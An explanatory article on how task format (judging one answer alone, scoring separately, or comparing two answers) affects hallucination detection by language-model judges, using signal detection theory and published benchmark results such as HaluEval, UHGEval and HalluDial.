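# Judging one answer alone or choosing between two: how task format changes error detection by language models

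## What does it mean to judge an answer alone or against another?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. People cannot check everything these models write, so developers use language models for part of the checking. The checking model can receive one answer and report whether it contains an error, or receive a correct and a wrong answer to the same question and report which is wrong. The two set-ups give different accuracy figures, and published studies disagree about which is higher. Some of the difference arises because guessing affects the two figures differently. Some may also come from what a second answer reveals about the first.

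Definitions of hallucination vary. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark, or fixed set of test items, for hallucination detection, includes any content that conflicts with a source or cannot be verified against known facts. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) asks test designers to name a reference first. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false against that reference, and a claim that nobody can check is marked unknown. In the paper's example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true of the world but contradicts the passage, so the verdict depends on the reference. This narrower definition suits a comparison of formats better because it gives every test item a definite right verdict.

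A detector is a model or program that checks whether an answer contains an error. Researchers call a model that grades quality in general a "judge", and much of the evidence about formats comes from judges. An original answer is a correct one, and an altered answer is a version of it, or a rival to it, into which someone has put an error.

### One question, four prompts

Li and colleagues use a question about Zilpo Road, a nine-mile byway in Kentucky, as a worked example in their prompts. The question is which U.S. highway gives access to the road and is also known as Midland Trail. The original answer is U.S. Highway 60, and the altered answer is U.S. Highway 70. The same item can be used in every format. The prompts below are simplified.

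In a **single judgment** the detector sees one answer:

> Which U.S. highway, also called the Midland Trail, leads to Zilpo Road? Answer: U.S. Highway 70. Does this answer contain an error? Reply Yes or No.

The detector is not told whether this answer is wrong. Unless the tester supplies a source, it must rely on its training, and it must also decide how likely an error must be before it answers "Yes". Li and colleagues' prompt also describes the kinds of error to look for and gives examples of each.

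**Separate scoring** replaces the verdict with a number:

> Which U.S. highway, also called the Midland Trail, leads to Zilpo Road? Answer: U.S. Highway 70. How likely is it that this answer contains an error? Reply with a number from 0 to 100.

The tester sends the prompt again with Highway 60 in place of Highway 70, and a program compares the detector's two scores. Each prompt contains only one answer. Only the order of the scores matters, so a detector that gives the altered answer a 45 and the original a 40 passes, even though the scores are close. General-purpose judges often score several qualities at once. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses a single rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, so good prose can make up for a wrong fact.

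**Joint comparison**, also called pairwise judgment, puts both answers into one prompt:

> Which U.S. highway, also called the Midland Trail, leads to Zilpo Road? Answer A: U.S. Highway 60. Answer B: U.S. Highway 70. Exactly one of these answers contains an error. Which one?

When a detector compares two answers and is told that exactly one is wrong, being sure about either answer settles both. If the answers differ only in a number, the error must be in that number. Liang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *UHGEval*, a Chinese benchmark built from news articles, similarly argue that a contrasting option reduces the need to recall facts, and they rank single judgment as the harder task.

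Many joint prompts do not guarantee that exactly one answer is right. Liang and colleagues ask which of two texts is more realistic and accurate. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) let the judge declare a tie in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early and influential description of these formats. With wording like this, both answers could be right or both wrong, so confidence in answer A proves nothing about answer B.

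**Reference-guided judgment** also shows two answers, but labels one of them:

> Which U.S. highway, also called the Midland Trail, leads to Zilpo Road? Correct answer: U.S. Highway 60. Answer to check: U.S. Highway 70. Does the answer to check contain an error?

The detector is given one text that is known to be right and must decide whether the other is wrong. For an item this short, it only has to compare two numbers and needs no knowledge of Kentucky's roads. For longer answers, it must still distinguish differences in wording from differences in fact. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends this format for factual tasks where the judge may lack reliable knowledge.

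A model can also write the reference. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve ten maths problems and then gave it its own solutions as references when it judged other answers. This reduced the number of judgments in which it accepted a wrong answer from 14 of 20 to 3. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) mixed the two formats by adding a reference written by the model Sonnet 3.5 to a joint comparison. The accuracy of a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters rose from 60% to 70% on hard chat comparisons. On ordinary chat, the accuracy of a model with 0.6 billion parameters fell from 64% to 57%, so a very small judge may be unable to use the reference.

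### Chance, ties and the order of the answers

A detector's score is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would score. For each question, Li and colleagues draw the original or the altered answer at random, so a coin flip gets half of the single judgments right. The mix is different in the same benchmark's set of 5,000 ChatGPT replies, which people checked by hand. Of these, 977 (19.5%) contained hallucinations, so a detector that always answers "No" is right on 80.5% of them but catches no hallucinations. Two of the OpenAI models in the original tests scored 80.4%. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of wrong answers caught and the share of right answers passed, gives a detector that always answers "No" 50% whatever the mix.

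In a joint comparison with one wrong answer per pair, a random guess is right 50% of the time, but only a third of the time if the tester also allows "tie" as an answer. Zheng and colleagues likewise give 33% as the agreement between two random judges when ties count, and 50% when they leave out tied votes. When exactly one answer is wrong, a tie is never correct, so the tester has to decide how much credit to give it. Half a point brings a random guesser's average score back to 50%. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to single judgments, giving the detector half a point for answering "Uncertain".

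The treatment of ties matters most in separate scoring, where they are common. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell which of two replies makes appropriate use of a user's history. Five judge models separately scored the replies in 403 matched pairs on a scale from 1 to 5. They put the right reply ahead in 63.0% of pairs, tied the two in 35.9%, and put the wrong reply ahead in only about 1%. In joint comparison the same judges reached 89.0%. The gain from comparison is 26 points under the benchmark's scoring rule, which counts every tie as a failure. If each tie earned half a point, separate scoring would reach about 81%, and the gain would be 8 points.

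A finer scale does not always solve this. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 rate chatbot replies from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 distinct values, and its scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. A joint prompt that explicitly allowed ties produced them on 3.9%. Here the gap remains even when each tie counts as half an agreement. Separate scoring then agreed with the reference labels on 60.5% of pairs and joint comparison on 80.6%. Landesberg's labels concern the general quality of replies, and those of *PersEvalBench* concern the use of a user's history, so neither study estimates the gain for detecting factual errors.

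Joint comparison is prone to position bias, a tendency to choose the first or the second answer regardless of its content. Zheng and colleagues measured this bias by showing models pairs of very similar answers, then swapping the order and asking again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs. Claude-v1 did so on 23.8% and favoured the first answer on 75.0%. These models date from 2023, and even people could not always tell the answers apart. The bias has since shrunk but not disappeared. Jayarao and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model kept its verdict on 83% of pairs when it answered directly and on 91% when it reasoned first.

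This is why careful testers show each pair twice, once with Highway 60 first and once with Highway 70 first. Suppose a detector always picks the second answer as the wrong one. It would score 100% if the altered answer always came second, but over both orders it scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

The two common ways to combine results from both orders give different scores. One is to average them, which *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) describes as the design of a careful pairwise evaluation. The stricter rule, which Zheng and colleagues adopted, awards a win only when the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and otherwise records a tie. If these ties earn no credit, chance accuracy falls to 25%, because a judge guessing at random must be right twice. In *PersEvalBench*, judges averaged 89.0% across the two orders. They chose the same reply in both orders on 90.5% of pairs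 and were right in only one order on the other 9.5%, so they were right in both orders on about 84%.

### Where altered answers come from

Correct answers are easy to find in existing datasets, but plausible wrong answers are harder to collect, so most benchmark designers make them. Li and colleagues used ChatGPT to write wrong answers and then to select from them.

The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts, and had known answers. ChatGPT received each question, its right answer and a passage of relevant knowledge, with instructions to write a plausible but false answer. The instructions described four ways to go wrong: contradict the passage, misunderstand the question, answer at the wrong level of detail, or draw a conclusion that the passage does not support. They also limited the false answer to about five words more than the right one.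 ChatGPT did this twice per question, once with all the instructions in a single message and once after receiving them piece by piece in a conversation.

In the second step, ChatGPT saw the two false answers together and had to select the best and correct one. The examples in the prompt, including the Zilpo Road item, paired a right answer with a false one, but in the real cases both candidates were false. The candidate that ChatGPT picked went into the benchmark as the more plausible of the two. The selection step is therefore also a joint comparison, but a detector that assumed exactly one answer was wrong would be mistaken. In a typical result, the false answer to a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 is "Labour Party" instead of "Conservative". The procedure yielded 10,000 each of false answers to questions, false dialogue replies and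 false summaries. Whether such answers can be recognized by something other than their falsity is a separate problem.

Designers still work this way in 2026. Qiu and colleagues built about 42,000 pairs by altering names, numbers and details in Wikipedia passages and other texts. They argue that natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label. Their smaller test sets never include both an original and its altered copy, which keeps a single judgment from accidentally becoming a comparison.

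Other test material consists of errors that models made without being told to. Li and colleagues collected 977 hallucinated ChatGPT replies of this kind. These made up 19.5% of the replies, which overstates the usual error rate because the researchers kept only the queries on which three ChatGPT replies differed most. Liang and colleagues also collected unprompted errors, by having five Chinese models continue news articles. They selected continuations that read fluently but matched the article poorly, then had GPT-4 and then people verify the errors. Of more than 17,000 candidates, 5,141 passed. Liang and colleagues doubt that errors written to order resemble the ones models make by themselves, though they acknowledge that they have not tested this.

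The origin of an error also affects what a comparison can reveal. The two highway answers differ in only one number, so the difference points to the mistake. A natural error has no corrected version, so a tester has to find another text to compare it with, such as the sentence that actually came next in the news article. Those two texts can differ in almost every word, and then the differences don't point to the mistake. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) sort benchmarks into natural, semi-natural and synthetic ones and conclude that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark. A high score on altered answers is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch a chatbot's spontaneous mistakes.

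### Who has one answer and who has several

A deployed monitor checks a chatbot's replies while people are using it. It usually has only one answer to judge and no correct version to compare it with. The monitor has to pass the reply or stop it, and Belikova and Rykov list such output filtering among the uses of verdicts on whole responses. Grading is similar, but the judge can have a correct answer for comparison. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge marks one student's solution at a time and has a reference answer because exams have answer keys.

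Developers who train or rank models have several answers and mostly need to know which is better. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) names model evaluation and learning from AI feedback as applications of pairwise judging. *Ask Which, Not How Good* notes that popular rankings such as Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval 2 are also pairwise. Reward models, which score answers to train another model, can involve both formats. Liang and colleagues recommend paired judgments for training reward models, while *RealMath-Eval* lists these models under single scoring. Both are reasonable, since developers commonly train a reward model on pairs and then have it score answers one by one.

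The remaining large use is best-of-N selection, in which a system writes N answers to the same question and a judge picks one to keep. Comparing every pair takes many more judgments than scoring each answer alone, because the number of pairs grows with the square of N. Four answers need 4 separate scores, or 12 comparisons if every pair appears in both orders. Sixteen answers need 16 scores or 240 comparisons. The judge also loses the guarantee that made the highway question easier, which was that one of the answers was correct. If all sixteen answers name the wrong highway, a judge that must choose will still pick a wrong answer.

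## How much should the score rise when the same detector is given a pair?

A detector that judges 70% of single answers correctly should find the wrong answer in about 77% of pairs, even if it gains nothing from seeing two answers side by side. The extra seven points follow from signal detection theory, the mathematics of noisy decisions. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s and 1960s to study how people detect faint signals, and David Green and John Swets set it out in a 1966 textbook.

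### Evidence, noise and the threshold

The theory divides a judgment into an impression and a decision. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects in multialternative detection* (Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2013) describes the impression as a number that varies randomly from trial to trial around an average that depends on the signal's strength. The observer answers "Yes" when the number exceeds a cut-off.

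For an error detector, the number is the evidence against an answer, meaning how wrong the answer looks. In the Zilpo Road example, U.S. Highway 70 will usually look more wrong than U.S. Highway 60, but a detector with patchy knowledge of Kentucky's roads will sometimes rate Highway 60 as more wrong. Over many questions, the evidence against right answers forms a bell-shaped curve, and the evidence against wrong answers forms a second curve that sits higher on the scale and overlaps the first.

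Sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations of the noise. At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the detector can only guess, while at d' = 3 they barely overlap. The threshold is the level of evidence above which the detector calls an answer wrong. Moving the threshold doesn't change d', but lowering it catches more wrong answers and also flags more right ones.

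A test with Yes/No verdicts yields a hit rate, the share of wrong answers caught, and a false-alarm rate, the share of right answers called wrong. Sensitivity follows from the two:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(69%) is 0.5. Suppose one detector catches 69% of wrong answers and flags 31% of right ones, while another catches 31% and flags 7%. Both have a d' of 1, but the first has the higher balanced accuracy because the second uses a stricter threshold for flagging an answer.

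This formula is valid only if both curves are normal and equally wide. In *Triangles in ROC space*, Macmillan and Creelman (1996) showed that some popular alternatives, which also need only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, each imply a particular shape for the curves. Many psychologists had chosen these measures believing that they assumed nothing about the curves. A measure free of such assumptions needs hit rates at many thresholds, which a single set of Yes/No verdicts cannot provide.

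### From one answer to two

Put the centre of the right answers at 0 and the centre of the wrong answers at d'. If both kinds are equally common, the best threshold lies halfway, at d'/2, where the curves cross. The detector then catches a wrong answer unless noise pulls the evidence down by more than d'/2. The probability of this success is Φ(d'/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x standard deviations. Right answers pass with the same probability, so the best possible balanced accuracy is

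single accuracy = Φ(d'/2)

With a pair there is no threshold to set, because the detector can name whichever answer has more evidence against it. On average the wrong answer is ahead by d'. Each answer brings its own noise, and the variances of independent noises add, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2. The detector is right whenever the difference comes out above zero:

pairwise accuracy = Φ(d'/√2)

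A detector that does better than guessing always scores higher on pairs, Φ(d'/√2), than on single answers, Φ(d'/2), because √2 is smaller than 2. The gain comes from reading the second answer, which adds an independent measurement and improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √2. A detector that read only answer A, applied its best threshold, and named answer B as the one with the error whenever A passed would still score Φ(d'/2) on pairs. Sridharan and colleagues describe the same strategy in experiments with people, where someone who can see only one of two locations names the other whenever nothing appears in the visible one.

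| Best single accuracy | d' | Pairwise accuracy | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 64.0% | 4.0 |
| 70% | 1.05 | 77.1% | 7.1 |
| 80% | 1.68 | 88.3% | 8.3 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 96.5% | 6.5 |

The score rises most, by 8.3 points, when accuracy on single answers is about 80%. At 90% the rise is only 6.5 points, but the error rate still falls from 10% to 3.5%. If a published gap is much larger than eight points, either one of the assumptions doesn't hold or seeing both answers improved the detector's judgment.

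### Why separate scores of random pairs give the AUROC

If the detector scores each answer separately, the tester can try every threshold afterwards and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each one. The result is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is 0.5 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect detector. Macmillan and Creelman credit Green with the 1964 result that this area equals the accuracy of an unbiased observer choosing between two alternatives.

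If a right answer has an error score of 40, the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher is the share of wrong answers above 40, which is the hit rate at a threshold of 40. Averaging this chance over all right answers gives the probability that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one. This average equals the area under the ROC curve, because using each right answer's score as a threshold moves the false-alarm rate from 0 to 1 in equal steps. The result also holds with ties if each counts as half a success, because the ROC curve is a straight line across tied scores. The score distributions don't have to be bell-shaped.

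*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) illustrates the result with a radiologist who rated 109 CT scans from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The 58 normal and 51 abnormal scans make 2,958 possible pairs. The abnormal scan had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs and the lower in 161, and the other 310 were tied. If each tie counts as half correct, the ratings order 89.3% of pairs correctly, which is also the area under the ROC curve. The best single cut-off, which counts ratings of 4 and 5 as abnormal, has a balanced accuracy of 81.9%. The normal-curve formula converts 81.9% into about 90%, so it works well for this radiologist. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings has an area of 91.1%, so the coarse five-step scale lowered the area by about two points.

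A Yes/No verdict is the coarsest scale. Suppose a tester collects Yes/No verdicts on both answers and gives the detector one point when only the wrong answer gets a "Yes" and half a point when the verdicts agree. The pair score then equals the balanced accuracy, whatever the threshold. Pairing doesn't raise the score here because the verdicts don't record the differences in degree that decide close pairs.

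The AUROC also has an upper limit that does not depend on the shape of the curves. If the best balanced accuracy at any threshold is b, the hit rate cannot exceed the false-alarm rate by more than 2b − 1, so the AUROC cannot exceed 1 − 2(1 − b)². For b = 80%, this limit is 92%. The largest rise it allows from balanced accuracy to AUROC is 12.5 points, from 75% to 87.5%. The limit applies to random pairs and the best threshold, and benchmarks often violate both conditions.

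### Two ordinary causes of a larger gap

The first is a badly placed threshold. Take a detector with d' = 1 and a threshold one unit above the best position. It catches 31% of wrong answers and passes 93% of right ones, so its balanced accuracy is 62% instead of 69%. Its pairwise accuracy is still 76%, because choosing the more suspicious answer involves no threshold. The gap between the two scores doubles from 7 points to 14, although the detector's evidence is the same.

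Changing the answer format can easily shift a language model's threshold. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models play survey respondents and react to 210 value statements. On a scale from 0 to 10, 74.5% of the responses were in favour, compared with 60.7% when the models had to answer Yes or No. In a second task, the models classified news headlines as positive or negative, and called 23.2% positive when "Yes" meant positive but 59.3% when "No" did. These tasks concern opinion and tone, so the shifts may differ in size for factual errors. But a tester who changes "Does this contain an error?" to "Is this correct?" has no reason to expect the threshold to stay the same.

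The second cause is that questions differ. A detector may find every answer about a little-known road suspicious and every answer about Paris plausible. This adds noise when the detector judges one answer alone. In a matched pair, both answers belong to the same question, so the effect raises or lowers both scores together and cancels out when they are compared.

Suppose d' is 1 when measured against the noise within a question, and suspicion varies between questions by as much as that noise. The total standard deviation for answers from mixed questions is then √2. The best accuracy on single answers falls to Φ(1/(2√2)), or 64%. The AUROC of the pooled scores is Φ(1/2), or 69%, because most of the pairs it compares are answers to different questions. Matched pairs still give Φ(1/√2), or 76%, even though the detector scores each answer separately. That is 12 points above the best accuracy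 on single answers.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, scored answers to multiple-choice science questions from the internal activity of a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The model processed one answer at a time, so no answer could affect another's score. Pooled over 1,999 answers to 500 questions, the scores had an AUROC of 0.693. If questions did not differ, that AUROC would imply that the right answer scored highest of four about 46% of the time, but the observed rate was 61.1%. A simpler score, based on the probability the model assigns to the words of each answer, had an AUROC of 0.578. Under the same assumption, this implies a rate of about 33%, and the observed rate was 41.0%.

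Differences between questions would explain both results. Under the normal-curve model, 61.1% accuracy at picking the right answer from four options corresponds to a d' of about 1.2 within a question and roughly 80% accuracy on matched pairs. The pooled AUROC is about 11 points lower. To measure what joint comparison adds, a tester should compare it with separate scores on the same matched pairs, because the pooled AUROC that most papers report is too low a baseline.

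### Position bias

In a joint comparison, the order of the answers can act like a misplaced threshold. Suppose a detector with d' = 1 is biased towards choosing the second answer as the wrong one, as if that answer had one extra unit of evidence against it. When the altered answer comes second, accuracy is Φ((1 + 1)/√2), or 92%. When it comes first, accuracy is Φ((1 − 1)/√2), or 50%. The average is 71%, five points below the 76% expected without the bias. The bias lowers the average because accuracy has less room to rise near 100% than to fall in the middle of the scale.

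Averaging z-scores instead of percentages removes the loss, because the bias adds to one z-score exactly what it takes from the other. Here z(92%) is 1.41 and z(50%) is 0. Their mean is 0.71, which converts back to 76%. Someone who used this detector with the answers in random order would get 71%, but the detector could reach 76% without the bias.

The correction fails when the bias is extreme. A detector that always names the second answer is right 100% of the time in one order and 0% in the other, and neither rate has a finite z-score. Testers usually add half a case to each count to make the z-scores finite, but no correction can recover the detector's sensitivity, because its verdicts contain no information about it.

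Research on people suggests some caution even in milder cases. In *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney treat four common claims about experiments in which a person chooses between two successive stimuli as hypotheses to test. These include the claims that the procedure is unbiased, that it does not itself alter sensitivity, and that it brings the √2 gain. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) reanalysed published data and found order effects so strong and common that they refute the standard model, in which people compare two amounts of evidence. The usual explanation is a constant bias towards one position, which averaging z-scores removes. The paper also considers the possibility that people are sometimes undecided. If a detector favours one position only on some of the pairs it cannot decide, averaging z-scores corrects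 the bias only approximately.

### Dividing the gap

The three formats allow a tester to separate arithmetic from a real effect of comparison. Let S be the balanced accuracy of single judgments, P the accuracy of separate scoring on matched pairs with ties at half, and J the accuracy of joint comparison over both orders. Then

J − S = (P − S) + (J − P)

The first difference, P − S, comes from how detection is measured. It includes the loss from a misplaced threshold, the gain from a second piece of evidence, and the cancelling of differences between questions. It also includes the effect of the guarantee that exactly one answer is wrong, because the program that compares the two scores relies on it too. The second difference, J − P, is the effect of seeing both answers.

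The two causes from the worked cases can occur together. A detector with d' = 1 within questions, equal variation within and between questions, and a threshold one unit too high has a balanced accuracy of 61%. Moving the threshold to its best position raises this to 64%. Scoring random pairs gives 69%, and scoring matched pairs gives 76%. If the same detector then reached 80% in joint comparison, a paper that reported only the first and last figures would show a gain of 19 points, of which 4 would come from seeing both answers.

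J − P can be positive or negative. Seeing both answers in one prompt may lead the detector to check the one fact on which they differ, which would raise d'. It may also expose the detector to irrelevant differences in length or style that it could not compare when scoring each answer separately. Signal detection theory doesn't predict the size of either effect, so J − P must be measured experimentally.

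A coarse score can distort this division by producing many ties, as GPT-5's did in Landesberg's study. Joint comparison then gets credit for distinctions that the detector might have made alone if the scale had recorded them. Testers with access to a model's word probabilities can avoid this by using the probability of "Yes" as the score. The division can also be distorted because a model may use different evidence when asked for a rating than when asked for a verdict, in which case P − S no longer reflects measurement alone.

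### Do language models behave like signal detectors?

The theory predicts that a change in expectations will move the threshold but not d'. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this on six open-weight base models, which have only learned to predict text, and on the assistants made from them. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written.

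Raising the stated share moved the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts, so any shift would have been undetectable. The threshold moved by an average of 1.19 standard deviations over all 72 comparisons. Sensitivity changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction, though the confidence interval for the change excluded zero in 28 comparisons. For a detector with d' = 1, a change of 0.14 in sensitivity changes single accuracy by two or three points. Moving its threshold 1.19 standard deviations from the best position would lower single accuracy by about nine points. So the theory holds approximately, and the threshold is much less stable than sensitivity.

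The size of the shift was hard to predict. An ideal observer would change its log-odds, the logarithm of the odds it gives to "AI", by 2.77 between the two prompts. The base models changed theirs by 6% to 51% of that amount, and five of the six assistants by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. Telling a detector that half the answers it will see are wrong may therefore barely move its threshold or move it much too far. The order of the two options also mattered. OLMo 2, a base model, called 89% of short chat messages AI-written with one order and none with the other.

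Some of the models had negative sensitivity. The assistant version of Qwen3 8B had a d' of −1.01 on newspaper texts (equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.24), which means that it tended to judge human texts as more AI-written than AI texts. A bad threshold cannot produce a negative d', since it can only hide good evidence. Laubrock's test concerns authorship, and the same measurements on factual errors could give different results.

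Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, ran a more demanding test of the conversion between formats on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, each model answered trivia questions in its own words, and its confidence was the average log-probability of those words. In the other, it chose among four options on 2,000 questions from the same collection, TriviaQA. If both tasks drew on the same evidence, the AUROC of the confidence scores should predict the share of correct choices. The predictions below use the equal-variance formula.

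| Model | AUROC of confidence | Predicted four-choice accuracy | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.773 | 57% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.713 | 49% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.836 | 67% | 80.4% |

The predictions are far off, and the model with the highest AUROC scores lowest in the choice task. Cacioli computed d' values of 3.31, 2.85 and 1.91 from the choices. The corresponding sensitivities from the confidence scores were 1.39, 1.97 and 1.45.

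Much of this probably reflects the wrong answers rather than the format. The wrong answers in the first task were the models' own, and a model tends to write answers to which it assigns high probability. Those in the second were distractors that Cacioli had selected. When Cacioli compared the probabilities of correct answers with those of the models' own errors, sensitivity was close to zero in most conditions. It was between 1.7 and 3.4 when the wrong answers were randomly sampled. d' therefore depends on the items as well as the detector, so converting a score from one format to the other makes sense only if the items are the same.

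Other features of the study also widened the difference. In a spot check, the automatic marking of the open answers missed 30.1% of the correct ones, which lowers the measured sensitivity. Accuracies near 100% make d' imprecise. The choice task showed all four options in one prompt, so the result includes any benefit of seeing them together.

Attempts to move only the threshold were less successful here than in Laubrock's study. System prompts that asked for caution shifted it by 0.11 at most and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, changed both the threshold and the AUROC. Cacioli attributes this to temperature changing the answer itself as well as the confidence in it. Testers comparing formats should hold such settings fixed.

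The assumption of equal spread failed too. In all 42 of Cacioli's conditions, scores varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones. At a temperature of 1.0, the spread for incorrect answers was 0.54 to 0.84 times the spread for correct ones. Similarly, people's evidence often varies more when a signal is present, according to *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*.

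Unequal spreads change the figures in the conversion table. When the ratio of the spreads is 0.6, an AUROC of 76% corresponds to a best single accuracy of about 71.5%, compared with 69% for equal spreads. The expected rise is then 4.5 points instead of 7, so a tester who relied on the table would attribute too much of an observed gap to arithmetic. Differences between questions cause an error in the opposite direction. A tester can measure P directly, without assumptions about spread or independence, by scoring both answers in each matched pair separately.

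## Does seeing both answers help a model find the hallucination?

In 2023 and 2024, three groups of researchers each tested models in both formats, and their results conflict. In one test, ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points when it saw both answers. In a Chinese test, seven of eleven models improved, by two to four points. In the third, GPT-4 found the wrong answer in 88% of pairs, while several smaller models did no better than guessing. Probability alone can explain the gains of the best GPT-4 version, since a model can score higher on pairs without judging each answer any better. Some weaker models scored lower on pairs than they would have if they had judged one answer and ignored the other.

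### Scores in the two formats

Li and colleagues ran the first of these tests on ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo at the time). In the single judgments, ChatGPT saw either the original or the altered version of each item. They then added the correct version and tested whether ChatGPT could tell the two apart.

| Material | Single judgment | With both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 62.59% | 49.19% |
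| Dialogue replies | 72.40% | 68.67% |
| Summaries | 58.53% | 49.46% |

In question answering and summarization, ChatGPT did no better than chance at identifying the hallucination when it saw both versions. Li and colleagues report no comparison for the ChatGPT replies that people checked by hand, which have no corrected versions.

Their account of this test is four sentences long. They print the prompts for writing, selecting and judging the altered answers, but not the prompt for comparing them. They also don't say which answer came first, whether they told ChatGPT that exactly one was wrong, or how they scored replies that chose neither. They may even have labelled the correct answer, but then ChatGPT failed to detect that "U.S. Highway 70" differs from a text marked as correct, so they more likely showed it both answers together without labels.

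Liang and colleagues tested eight Chinese models and three from OpenAI on continuations of news articles. In a single judgment, the model read the opening of an article and one continuation, then decided whether that continuation was realistic. In a joint comparison, it read the true continuation and a false one and chose the more realistic and accurate. Both prompts included three worked examples, and the researchers balanced the right and wrong cases.

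| Model | Single judgment | Joint comparison | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquila-34B | 49.86% | 54.29% | +4.43 |
| Qwen-14B | 50.58% | 54.74% | +4.16 |
| Baichuan2-53B | 50.81% | 54.67% | +3.86 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 46.88% | 50.23% | +3.35 |
| GPT4-1106 | 57.38% | 60.35% | +2.97 |
| Xinyu2-70B | 55.04% | 57.93% | +2.89 |
| Xinyu-7B | 48.66% | 50.58% | +1.92 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 43.87% | 43.59% | −0.28 |
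| GPT3.5-Turbo | 50.02% | 49.03% | −0.99 |
| InternLM-20B | 51.01% | 49.43% | −1.58 |
| GPT4-0613 | 57.42% | 55.20% | −2.22 |

Most of these scores are based on four to five thousand replies, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about one point. The scores of Xinyu-7B and of the last four models apart from GPT4-0613 changed too little to interpret. Unusable replies add to the uncertainty. Baichuan2-53B gave only 1,478 usable single judgments but 4,443 usable comparisons, so its two scores mostly concern different articles. Qwen-14B, by contrast, gave 5,130 usable replies in each format.

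The November 2023 version of GPT-4 did five points better than the June version in joint comparison, while its single score was just 0.04 points lower. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a "seesaw", in which an update improves one ability at the expense of another, but the drop is too small to support the claim that the other ability got worse.

Because of an oversight in data collection, Baichuan models wrote two-thirds of the false continuations, so Liang and colleagues recalculated the scores on a balanced subset with 327 errors from each of five models. Eight of the eleven models scored higher on this subset, including GPT4-1106, which rose from 61.28% to 65.34%. GPT4-0613 fell from 59.73% to 58.79%. The overall pattern stayed the same, though individual models' scores shifted by as much as five points.

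The third test comes from *HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of conversations in which one speaker asks for information. The detector sees a passage of relevant knowledge with each conversation, so it can check a reply against the text instead of relying on memory. GPT-4-1106 wrote two altered versions of each correct reply, one that contradicts the passage and one that adds claims the passage does not support. Neither version could be more than six words longer than the original.

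In the joint comparison, fifteen models saw an original and an altered reply and had to answer "1" or "2". Luo and colleagues tested every model with the replies in both orders. The table shows results for eight of the models.

| Model | Wrong reply first | Wrong reply second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 90.56% | 85.89% | 88.20% |
| DeepSeek 67B | 70.27% | 92.38% | 81.33% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.35% | 65.36% | 80.76% |
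| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 70.33% | 73.40% | 71.87% |
| Vicuna 33B | 7.58% | 98.05% | 53.29% |
| Vicuna 7B | 97.63% | 4.64% | 51.13% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.28% | 99.83% | 50.05% |
| Vicuna 13B | 70.12% | 23.83% | 46.97% |

Vicuna 7B named the first reply almost every time, and DeepSeek 7B named the second almost every time. Luo and colleagues conclude that large models recognize the wrong reply and small ones choose almost at random. Size is only a rough guide, however, since InternLM2 7B scored 59.37%, six points higher than Vicuna 33B.

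### What the single scores predict

A detector with unchanged sensitivity scores higher on pairs than on single answers, so a higher score on pairs is not by itself evidence that comparison helped. None of these researchers reports separate scores for the two answers, so nobody can measure the effect of comparison directly from their data. But we can use scores on single answers to predict accuracy on pairs, which should be Φ(d'/√2) if the detector's best balanced accuracy on single answers is Φ(d'/2).

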